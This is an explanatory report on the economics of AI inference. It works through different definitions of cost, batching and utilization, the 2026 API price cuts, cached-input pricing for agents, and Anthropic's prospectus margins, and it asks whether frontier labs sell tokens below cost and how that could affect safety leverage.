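# Subsidized AI inference: pricing below cost, market concentration and leverage over safety standards

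## What does it mean to sell AI inference below cost?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer in a chat window or a piece of computer code. It comes after training, in which a developer feeds the model large amounts of data until it has learned the patterns in them. *How the Economics of Inference Can Maximize AI Value*, a primer from the AI chipmaker Nvidia, treats training as essentially a one-time cost, whereas every request to the trained model adds a new cost.

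A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models (frontier models) and sell inference on them to businesses and the public. Many people believe that these companies sell inference below cost to win customers whom they can charge more later. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* gives the popular version of this claim, that AI companies are getting users hooked on prices that cannot last, as Amazon and Uber once did. Whether the claim is true depends on the companies' prices and accounts. It also depends on what "cost" means, and people who argue about AI prices often mean quite different things by it.

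Sellers meter inference in tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. The model takes in a request as input tokens and writes its reply as output tokens. Software developers usually buy through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model, and pay for each input and output token. Ordinary users mostly use the same models in an app, either free with a usage cap or for a flat monthly subscription. Large organizations negotiate their own contracts. Cloud companies resell other developers' models alongside their own services, and makers of coding tools and other apps buy tokens wholesale and build them into products they price themselves. Any firm with the hardware can sell inference on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

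Only the API has a set price per token. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays $20 per million tokens if they use one million, but $2 per million if they use ten million. A free user pays nothing. A company can therefore earn more than its cost per token from one customer and less from another, while running the same model on the same machines.

### Why a token has no single cost

Inference runs on specialized chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), and an idle chip costs its owner or renter nearly as much as a busy one, so operators process many requests together in a batch. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), a paper on data centers and the power grid, explains that at each step the chip generates one new token for every request in the batch.

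Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out why batching saves so much. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory and then do arithmetic with them. The reading takes as long for one request as for a hundred, whereas the arithmetic grows with every request. In the simplest case (a single chip, short texts, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token) the chip time per token is

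$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes each one takes up, $b$ the number of requests in the batch, $B$ the bytes the chip can read per second and $C$ the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The batch size $b$ appears only in the reading term. Suppose, in invented round numbers, that reading the model takes 50 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.2. A request on its own then uses 50 milliseconds of chip time per token. In a batch of 50 it uses 1 millisecond, and in a batch of 250 it uses 0.2. Past 250 the saving stops and every user just waits longer. Erdil's fuller model, with the work spread over many chips, adds a trade-off between speed and cost: a provider can give each user faster replies, but at a higher cost per token.

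All this assumes that enough requests arrive to fill the batch. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how cost changes with the request rate on a cloud machine with two Nvidia H100 chips running the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. The machine rented for $13.96 an hour in both cases, but it produced about 0.9 million tokens an hour at the lower rate and about 16 million at the higher rate.

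A frontier company has far more traffic than Patil's test server, so idle chips probably raise its cost per token much less, but they still raise it. Over one day in February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 278 server nodes of eight chips each at the peak and 226.75 on average, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. DeepSeek put its cost for the day at about $87,100, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure covers only the average number of nodes and leaves out the spare ones, which is reasonable because DeepSeek moves spare nodes to research and training at night, as The Decoder reported. A company with no other use for them would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, or about $107,000 for the same tokens.

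Companies also have to commit to chips before they know how many requests they will get. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public, gives an example. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company must pay for its computing while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

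Tokens also differ in cost. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) notes that output costs more than input, because output is generated sequentially and ties up scarce memory bandwidth, and that a long conversation takes up more of the same memory as it grows. Some input costs very little because it is served from a cache of work the machines have already done, as 56.3% of DeepSeek's input tokens were. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes token cost as "not a fixed scalar". *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that a longer reply can lower the energy used per token while raising the energy used by the whole request. Any single figure for "the cost of a token" is therefore an average over some mix of requests, at some level of traffic.

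### Four meanings of cost

Competition authorities faced the problem of defining cost long before AI, in industries such as telecommunications, drugs and software. The International Competition Network's *Unilateral Conduct Workbook* (2012), a manual for agencies that enforce competition law, describes several measures of cost, four of which apply to inference.

The marginal cost of inference is the cost of serving one more request. If a batch has room, that is little more than some extra electricity, since the chip has to read the model's parameters anyway. If every chip is full, marginal cost can be much higher, because one more request may require another machine.

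Average variable cost is the sum of all costs that rise with use, mainly computing time, divided by the number of tokens sold. Which costs count as variable depends on the period. Chips are a fixed cost over an afternoon, but over a year or two a company can rent more of them or let some contracts lapse. Measured over a year, variable cost therefore includes the rent of the chips that serve customers, even for the hours they are idle.

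Long-run average incremental cost covers everything the company spent because of this product, including what it spent before the first sale, which for an AI model includes training. Full company cost (the workbook's "average total cost") adds a share of the costs that the company's products have in common, such as management and offices, and for an AI developer also the research that goes into later models. An economist would also include a reasonable return for shareholders, which an accountant does not record as an expense.

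Dividing up these costs is partly guesswork. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's model GPT-5 and found no clear way to decide how much research cost to assign to it. OpenAI presumably used what it learned from earlier reasoning models to develop GPT-5, and it is unclear whether the model's cost should include failed experiments.

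In company accounts, gross margin is the share of revenue left after what the company books as cost of revenue, which for an AI company is mainly the cost of serving paid requests. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research and training. Gross margin is the closest measure in the accounts of whether prices cover average variable cost, and operating margin is the closest measure of whether they cover the company's full costs.

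A company's reported margin is only a rough guide to whether it sells inference below cost. The company may book the computing that free users consume as a cost of revenue or as marketing, and the choice can change its gross margin considerably even though its spending stays the same. Total computing spending is not a reliable measure either, because it includes more than serving customers, as the research firm Sacra points out about Anthropic. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cited a margin of 85% in its headline, while Mowshowitz gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. These figures need not conflict, because a margin depends on which costs are subtracted from revenue.

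### One product, four answers

Suppose a company has one model and sells it only through an API, at $10 per million tokens. In a year it sells ten trillion tokens, for $100 million in revenue. Serving those tokens costs $60 million in computing, including idle hours. Training the model cost $70 million, and the company replaces it after a year. Research on the next model, salaries, offices and marketing cost another $50 million. When demand is low, the electricity for extra requests costs $1 per million tokens.

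| Cost test | Cost per million tokens | Result at a price of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $1 | profit of $9 |
| Average variable cost | $6 | profit of $4 |
| Long-run cost, with the model's training | $13 | loss of $3 |
| Full company cost | $18 | loss of $8 |

A company with a gross margin of 40% and an operating margin of minus 80% may or may not be selling below cost, depending on the test used.

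Whether a price is below cost can also depend on how long the model stays on sale. If the model sold for a second year at the same volume, its training would come to $3.50 per million tokens instead of $7, its long-run cost would fall to $9.50, and the $10 price would cover it. Real models may not stay on sale that long. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 earned a gross margin of about 30%, but that OpenAI replaced it too soon to recover its development cost.

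Much of the public argument comes from people using different tests without saying so. Axios asserts that a lab effectively loses money each time someone sends it a complex query, citing among other evidence a projection that OpenAI will burn $14 billion in 2026. But a company-wide loss does not show that the company loses money on each query. The invented company loses $80 million a year, yet for each million tokens it takes in $4 more than it spends on serving them.

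The blogger Sean Goedecke holds the opposite view, that inference is "obviously profitable". He cites reported gross margins of 70% to 80% and makes a rough check, starting with electricity. Four of Nvidia's older A100 chips running a mid-sized model use about 13 cents of electricity an hour and produce around two million tokens in that time, which works out to under 7 cents per million tokens. But electricity is close to marginal cost, and a company with a very low marginal cost can still make almost any profit or loss once the costs of chips and training are included. The company in the table could fit both writers' descriptions.

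### Subsidized, penetration and predatory prices

Three accusations tend to run together in this debate, and they need different evidence.

To call a price subsidized is to claim that it is below a specified cost and that investors, other customers or a business partner cover the difference. Supporting that claim requires comparing what a group of users pays with what it costs to serve them, and identifying where the rest of the money comes from. A low or falling price is not proof by itself. PitchBook observes that a price cut may reflect better economics or a subsidy, and that the price sheet doesn't show which. One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed that year's price decline to labs having to cut prices and customers moving to cheaper, simpler models, both of which one would expect with or without a subsidy. The subsidy can also come from a supplier. According to Axios, Microsoft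 supplies OpenAI with computing at below-market rates. If so, OpenAI could profit at a price that would lose money for a company paying the market rate.

In penetration pricing, a seller sets a low introductory price to win customers it expects to be profitable later, perhaps because they will pay more or because serving them will cost less. The price need not be below cost on any test. Showing that a seller has this plan would take internal forecasts or a discount with an end date, along with some reason to think the customers will stay. The practice is not sinister in itself, and the International Competition Network lists ordinary motives for a temporary low price, such as making a new product known or bringing in follow-on sales.

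Predatory pricing is the most serious of these charges and the hardest to prove. The seller prices below cost to drive out rivals or make them compete less hard, then charges more once this has worked. Proving it requires evidence that the seller is making a loss, that the low price can have this effect on rivals, and that the seller could then keep prices high for long enough to earn back its losses (recoupment). If new competitors can easily enter the market, the plan fails and customers keep the benefit of the low prices.

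The choice of cost test can determine whether a price counts as below cost. At $10, a rival that had the invented company's costs and had already trained its own model would stay in the market, since every million tokens brings in $4 more than it costs to serve. A newcomer that had yet to spend $70 million on training would face a long-run cost of $13 and stay out. A test against average variable cost would therefore allow the price despite the harm to the newcomer, while a test against long-run cost might condemn a company for pricing that is sensible once it has spent the training money. Competition law has not settled on either approach. The European Commission (2026), for instance, normally tests prices against the dominant firm's own costs, but may take into account the need to recover development costs in innovative industries.

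### Why prices might matter for safety

A safety standard is a requirement on how developers test, secure, monitor or release AI models, whether it comes from a law, a contract or an agreement between companies. Safety leverage is the power of governments, customers or rival companies to make a developer meet such a standard.

Prices could affect that power because testing and security take money and time, and a company in a price war may have little of either to spare if its rivals aren't spending them too. Cheap inference could also leave customers dependent on a few suppliers and unable to threaten to leave over safety, although a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Competition already seems to limit what one developer will promise. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other developers do, but it will slow the development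 of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does the same.

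## What does a token sell for, and what does it cost to serve?

In December 2026, the list price of a million output tokens ranged from $0.50 to $40, depending on the model. The table gives standard API prices in dollars per million tokens. "Cached input" is text that the seller has already processed and whose stored results it reuses. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's price page, all from October and November. The V4 Pro price comes from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the V4.1 Flash prices come from Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company.

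| Seller | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
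| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.075 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (to December 31) | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.075 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | V4 Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.044 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 |
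| DeepSeek (open-weight) | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 |

DeepSeek's peak hours are office hours in China. The company announced in September that it would phase out V4 Pro, but Yotta Labs still listed the model in October.

Buyers often pay more or less than the standard price. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer can wait up to eight hours for an answer, and charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast mode, so the same million output tokens can cost $24 or $120. The higher price for speed fits Erdil's point that faster replies cost the provider more. Some prices are also temporary. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until November 30, Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in price on January 1, and OpenAI's Ultrafast rate rises from three to six times the standard price in March 2027. A temporary discount is one sign of penetration pricing.

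### The price war of 2026

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled a timeline of the cuts between June and September, and the companies' own price lists confirm the cuts they cover. Prices below are per million output tokens unless marked otherwise.

The price war began in China. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April and priced V4 Flash at $0.28. In May it announced a permanent 75% discount on V4. That discount set off the price war among Chinese developers, according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. The larger V4 Pro then sold for $0.87, according to DeepSeek's page.

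On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 and a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $6. On July 30 it cut Luna's price by 80%, to $1.20. Woolf concluded from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. Anthropic had meanwhile launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $10, which it made permanent on August 10. On August 21 OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Sol to $20 for three months. Woolf calls this a cut of about 20%, which is right for the input price, but the output price fell by a third.

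DeepSeek raised its prices instead. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reported that the price of V4 Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours. V4 Pro went from $0.87 to $3.96, and its cached input to twelve times the old price. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more sensibly, according to *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (roughly, "Is DeepSeek no longer dirt cheap?") (Liu, 2026). The peak price is twice the off-peak price, as one would expect if DeepSeek's chips are fully used during the day.

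In September the cuts came almost weekly:

- **September 1:** Anthropic kept the output price of its flagship at $50 with Claude Fable 5.1, but cut cached input from $1 to $0.25.
- **September 3:** OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, also at $50, with cached input still at $1.
- **September 10:** DeepSeek announced V4.1 Flash, at $1.20 in peak hours. DeepSeek (2026) explained that the model cost less to serve and that it was passing the savings on.
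- **September 22:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.50, prices that OpenAI's rate list confirms. On the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $20, against $25 for Opus 5.
- **September 29:** OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of cached input to $0.10.

By mid-November Anthropic had cut its flagship's price to $40 with Fable 5.2. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that each cost 80% as much as its predecessor.

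Most of these cuts came with a new model, and a new model can be cheaper to run. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve" than Opus 5. The July cut to Luna is harder to explain this way, because Luna was the same model OpenAI had launched in June. OpenAI may have found a much cheaper way to run it. If not, either the June price included a very large margin or the July price included little or none. Woolf doubts that anyone cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure, and points to how easily programmers can now switch a coding tool from one model to another.

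### Why cached input matters so much to an agent's bill

Input and output prices get the headlines, but for an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing them and running tests) the cached-input price can matter more. The model keeps no memory between requests, so at every step the agent's software sends it the whole conversation so far. If the conversation starts at $c$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens a step, then over $n$ steps the model rereads

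$$(n-1)\,c + g\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

tokens that it has already seen. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

A coding session of 100 steps might begin with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of new material, such as test results. Over the session it writes 50,000 tokens, reads 218,000 for the first time and rereads about 11.7 million. Rereading makes up 98% of all tokens, in line with Woolf's estimate of 96% to 99%. The table shows the price of this session on three versions of Anthropic's flagship model, with first-time input at 1.25 times the normal rate, which is what Anthropic charges to store text in the cache for five minutes.

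| | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, 11.68 million tokens | $11.68 | $2.92 | $2.34 |
| First-time input, 0.218 million | $2.73 | $2.73 | $2.18 |
| Output, 0.05 million | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Total | $16.91 | $8.15 | $6.52 |

Input and output prices didn't change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, yet the bill fell by half. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, those prices fell by 20% and the bill by 61%. Woolf estimates that a 75% cut in the cached price makes the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, but seems to treat a share of tokens as a share of dollars. In this example the saving is 52%, and it reaches 68% only if the session runs to about 490 steps and nearly fills the model's million-token limit.

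Two sellers with the same headline prices can therefore charge an agent very different amounts. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a comparison of companies that host the model, lists the US host Baseten at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak prices. But Baseten charges $0.03 for cached input and DeepSeek charges $0.006, so the session above would cost about 48 cents at Baseten and 20 cents at DeepSeek.

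Cached input still costs money to serve because the chip has to keep the stored results in memory and read them again for every new token. According to Yotta Labs, V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much of this storage per token as V4 Flash did. When DeepSeek switched models, it cut the peak price of cached input by 57% but the price of output by only 9%, so it looks like the company passed on a saving.

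The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so higher token use can easily cancel out a cut in the token price. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost. At the "high" effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents, against 18.37 cents for GPT-6 Astra, a much bigger fall than the 20% cut in the token price. At the "max" setting, the newer model's drawing cost more, at 88.71 cents against 63.21. Each figure is for a single drawing, so the exact amounts don't mean much.

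### The longer trend

Prices had been falling fast for years before this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which covers prices from 2020 to early 2026, reports a 600-fold drop, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also far better than GPT-3, so GPT-4 is a better starting point for tracking the price of one level of capability. GPT-4 cost $30 in March 2023, and 23 months later Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it on most benchmarks at 1/300 of the price. The price of GPT-4's level of performance or better therefore halved about every three months on average.

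By that standard, the price cuts of 2026 were fast but not unheard of. The price of OpenAI's Sol line fell from $30 to $10 in three months, while the models got better.

Du's curves fitted over the whole period are much flatter, with prices halving every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, and no clear trend for flagships. The fits are loose ($R^2$ is 0.19 for cheap models and 0.31 for mid-priced ones), and Du sorts models into tiers by price, so a model that gets cheap enough moves into another tier. Flagship prices probably do lack a clear trend, though, because sellers keep adding better models at the top. Anthropic's Opus line fell from $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $20 for Opus 5.5, but in the meantime Fable launched above it at $50.

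Du credits nearly all of the fall to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper hardware. I would be careful about using this in a debate about subsidies, because Du's measure of productivity uses prices, not costs.

If investors paid for part of a price cut, the calculation would count that part as technical progress. Du's data also hint at large margins at the top of the market. OpenAI sold its reasoning model o1 for $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and a few months later DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55.

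### Estimating the cost of serving a token

To assess whether a price covers the cost of serving, Goedecke's *AI inference is obviously profitable* considers the electricity bill and then the cost of the chips. The example model has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token.

1. The four A100 chips cost $20,000 each and last five years, which comes to $1.83 an hour.
2. Electricity adds 13 cents an hour, and Goedecke allows the same again for cooling. The total is $2.09 an hour.
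3. The chips produce two million tokens an hour, or about 556 a second.
4. Dividing the one by the other gives $1.04 per million tokens, which Goedecke rounds to a dollar.

Goedecke doesn't give a batch size, but Erdil's formula implies a small one of about ten requests. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and four A100s can together read about 8 trillion bytes a second, so each step takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. At one token per request per step, ten requests would yield about 570 tokens a second, close to Goedecke's figure.

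With 64 requests, the reading takes just as long, and the arithmetic still finishes within that time. Real servers are slower than this because they also read the stored part of each conversation and pass data between chips. If each step took twice as long, the four chips would produce about 1,800 tokens a second, or 6.6 million an hour, at a cost of 32 cents per million.

All of this assumes the machine is busy around the clock. The next table varies utilization (the share of capacity in use). Goedecke's purchase cost works out to 52 cents per chip per hour, including power. The last column instead uses the rent of $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Rent also has to cover the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

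| Utilization | Batch of 10, owned chips | Batch of 64, owned chips | Batch of 64, chips at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.04 | $0.32 | $1.22 |
| 50% | $2.09 | $0.63 | $2.43 |
| 25% | $4.17 | $1.27 | $4.86 |
| 10% | $10.43 | $3.17 | $12.15 |

Serving the same model on the same four chips can cost 32 cents or $12 per million tokens. A large seller is probably near the top of the table. DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, when it had an average of 82% of its peak number of machines in service.

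DeepSeek reported a theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545%, meaning that revenue at list prices would have been 6.45 times the cost of computing. At that ratio, R1's input price of $0.55 per million tokens implies a cost of about 9 cents. Even if DeepSeek had paid for its spare machines all day, revenue would have been more than five times cost. The ratio is theoretical because it treats every token as sold at full price, including those that free users consumed, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's actual profit. But it suggests that R1's list price was far above the cost of serving it.

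### What independent hosts charge

The prices charged by hosts of open-weight models offer a second check. These hosts have no frontier model to train, and they can't expect to raise prices much later on, because anyone with the hardware can sell the same model. Their prices should therefore roughly cover their serving costs, although some hosts may also be using investors' money to sell below cost.

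Merge lists output prices for V4.1 Flash ranging from $0.42 at DeepInfra, during a 30% promotion, to $1.20 at Baseten, Novita and Telnyx. Luminal charges $0.54. Because prices for the same model vary nearly threefold, no single host's price is a precise measure of cost. The low prices are more informative because they show what at least some hosts think they can afford to charge.

The older V4 Flash is more useful here because its size is public. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the model at 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion used for each token, and offers it at $0.18 per million output tokens, or $0.09 for customers who can wait a day. DeepSeek's original price of $0.28 was therefore probably above the cost of serving the model efficiently, though it looked like a giveaway in April. The cost of serving V4 Pro is less clear. Goedecke assumed its market price of $0.87 was close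 to the true cost, but DeepSeek then raised its own price to $3.96 at peak hours. Either the old price was too low to last or the new one includes a large margin.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their closed models, which is the biggest gap in any outside estimate. It is still possible to calculate how large a model would have to be before its price no longer covered the cost of serving it. The calculation assumes that this cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, which probably overstates the cost of serving larger models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Beijing Business Today's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别"极致性价比"* (2026), 5.6 times as many as V4 Flash, but DeepSeek charges only three times as much for it. The table works out the break-even size twice, first using Doubleword's price as the cost of serving V4 Flash and then using DeepSeek's highest price.

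| Model | Output price | Break-even size if V4 Flash costs $0.18 | Break-even size if V4 Flash costs $1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $40.00 | 63 trillion parameters | 8.6 trillion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.00 | 16 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 790 billion | 110 billion |

The flagships would have to be enormous to lose money on each token at the first price, and very large even at the second. Luna could be priced above or below its serving cost. If any API tokens sell for less than they cost to serve, they are more likely to come from the cheapest models than from the most capable ones, although popular claims of below-cost pricing are usually about the most capable.

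These numbers are rough because outsiders don't know the batch sizes of closed models or how many of their parameters are active per token. Comparing only output prices also leaves out cached input, which is the largest part of many agents' bills.

### Whose cost of computing?

The price of a chip-hour is also uncertain because AI developers get discounts from partners, as OpenAI reportedly does from Microsoft. Axios notes that Wall Street sometimes calls such deals circular financing, in which a cloud company or chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends much of the money on the investor's products.

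For the batch of 64 at 50% utilization, a million tokens cost $2.43 to serve at the market rate of $2 per chip-hour. If a partner supplied the chips at $1 per hour, the same tokens would cost the developer $1.22. The developer could then charge $2 per million tokens and make a profit of 78 cents, while a competitor paying the market rate for chips would lose 43 cents at the same price. The partner bears the cost of the discount, perhaps in exchange for shares or a long contract, in which case the discount is partly a payment for those.

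A discount of this size probably doesn't matter much for the flagships, because the break-even sizes are already based on what other companies charge for inference and still leave a wide margin. But it could turn a loss into a profit for a model priced like Luna.

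## Do the companies' accounts show a loss on inference?

Anthropic's accounts don't show a loss on inference, and OpenAI's probably don't either. On average, customers have paid more than it cost to serve them. Both companies have reported very large losses, but these come mostly from research spending and non-cash changes in the value of their financing.

The best evidence is Anthropic's October 26 prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its November 2 amendment, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter figures. These figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

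### Anthropic's 85% gross margin

According to Kahn, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and booked $2.4 billion as cost of revenue. That is a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in Palazzolo's headline.

A margin this high is very new for Anthropic. Kahn reports that its cost of revenue grew by 135% in a year while its revenue grew by 1,300%. Those rates imply that the cost of serving each dollar of sales fell from about 88 cents in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Anthropic's gross margin in early 2025 was therefore only about 12%, so people who argued at the time that it barely covered its serving costs were roughly right.

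Analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis credit the improvement to newer hardware, better-optimized systems and more capable models, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (roughly, "SemiAnalysis interprets Anthropic's prospectus"). They put inference revenue at more than $60 million per megawatt of computing, up from about $16 million the year before. If the cost of a megawatt has stayed about the same, that near-fourfold rise explains most of the sixfold fall in cost per dollar of sales.

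SemiAnalysis also puts Anthropic's "incremental" gross margin, the share it keeps of each additional dollar of sales, at nearly 90%. This is consistent with the half-year figures, in which revenue rose by about $15.1 billion and cost of revenue by about $1.4 billion, so Anthropic kept 91% of the increase.

### What the 85% leaves out

Research computing is the largest omission. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers, by the company's estimate. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which can't be right because it is more than the whole bill. The figure is probably all research spending, salaries included.)

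It is harder to tell how Anthropic accounts for free use. If it books the computing for free users as marketing, the 85% figure makes its business look better than it is. But even if the entire $8.9 billion had gone on answering requests, paid and free, and none on research, revenue would still have been 1.8 times that amount, for a margin of 45%.

Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of what the customer pays. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue. Anthropic then records the cloud company's share under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written in June before the accounts were public. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps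 $20 and the computing costs $15. Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 85% on that sale, while treating the $20 as a cost of revenue gives 65%. The 65% figure is better for testing price against average variable cost, because Anthropic pays the $20 only when it makes the sale.

The third-quarter accounts allow a harsher test that gets around these classification problems. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion:

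| Expense, July to September 2026 | Billions |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 |
| Staff | $1.7 |
| Charges for matching employees' donations | $2.0 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | $3.9 |

The last row should include payments to cloud partners, along with advertising, offices and lawyers. If we count all the computing and all of "everything else" as costs of serving customers, the total is $13.8 billion, compared with revenue of $17.0 billion. Adding every employee's pay still leaves a surplus of $1.4 billion. So however Anthropic classifies free use and reseller payments, its average price was above its average variable cost.

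### Why earlier estimates were lower

In June, PitchBook (2026) inferred from computing data that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was about 44%. The difference from 85% is probably due to which computing is counted. Subtracting the cost of all computing, including research, from first-half revenue leaves 45% of that revenue. The same calculation for the second quarter alone leaves 52%, so PitchBook's figure was a bit low even on that basis, but it was published before the quarter ended.

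SemiAnalysis gives two margins that are just as far apart, an inference gross margin of 85% and a "compute margin" of 41%, and 许 warns readers not to substitute one for the other. The 41% is close to the 42% of third-quarter revenue that remained after all computing costs, so it probably deducts the cost of research computing as well.

The 85% figure is more relevant to whether Anthropic sells tokens below the cost of serving them, though it needs some adjustment for resellers and free users. The figures in the 40s are closer to a long-run test because they include the cost of computing for training. They are stricter than that test in one way, since they count research on future models against revenue from current customers.

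### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars. Most come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, and the rest are calculated from its nine-month totals.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
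| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

The fall from $2.08 to $1.72 drew attention in November, though the ratio was still better than in the first quarter. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and spending on computing by $4.3 billion. Some of the extra computing served new demand and some trained new models, but the ratio doesn't show how much went to each.

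Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, adds that the company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open.

When Anthropic's own chips are full, it has to rent more at the short-term price to serve another customer, so the marginal cost of a token is higher than the average cost. But the marginal cost is very unlikely to be higher than the price. With serving costs of 15 cents per dollar of sales, short-term chips would have to cost almost seven times as much as Anthropic's average chip before an average sale lost money.

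Anthropic also estimates that lower prices on new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3% of third-quarter sales, which seems small for a price war, but Anthropic made its main cuts in September and November, so much of their effect came after the quarter ended. The fourth-quarter accounts will be a much better test of whether the new prices still leave a wide margin.

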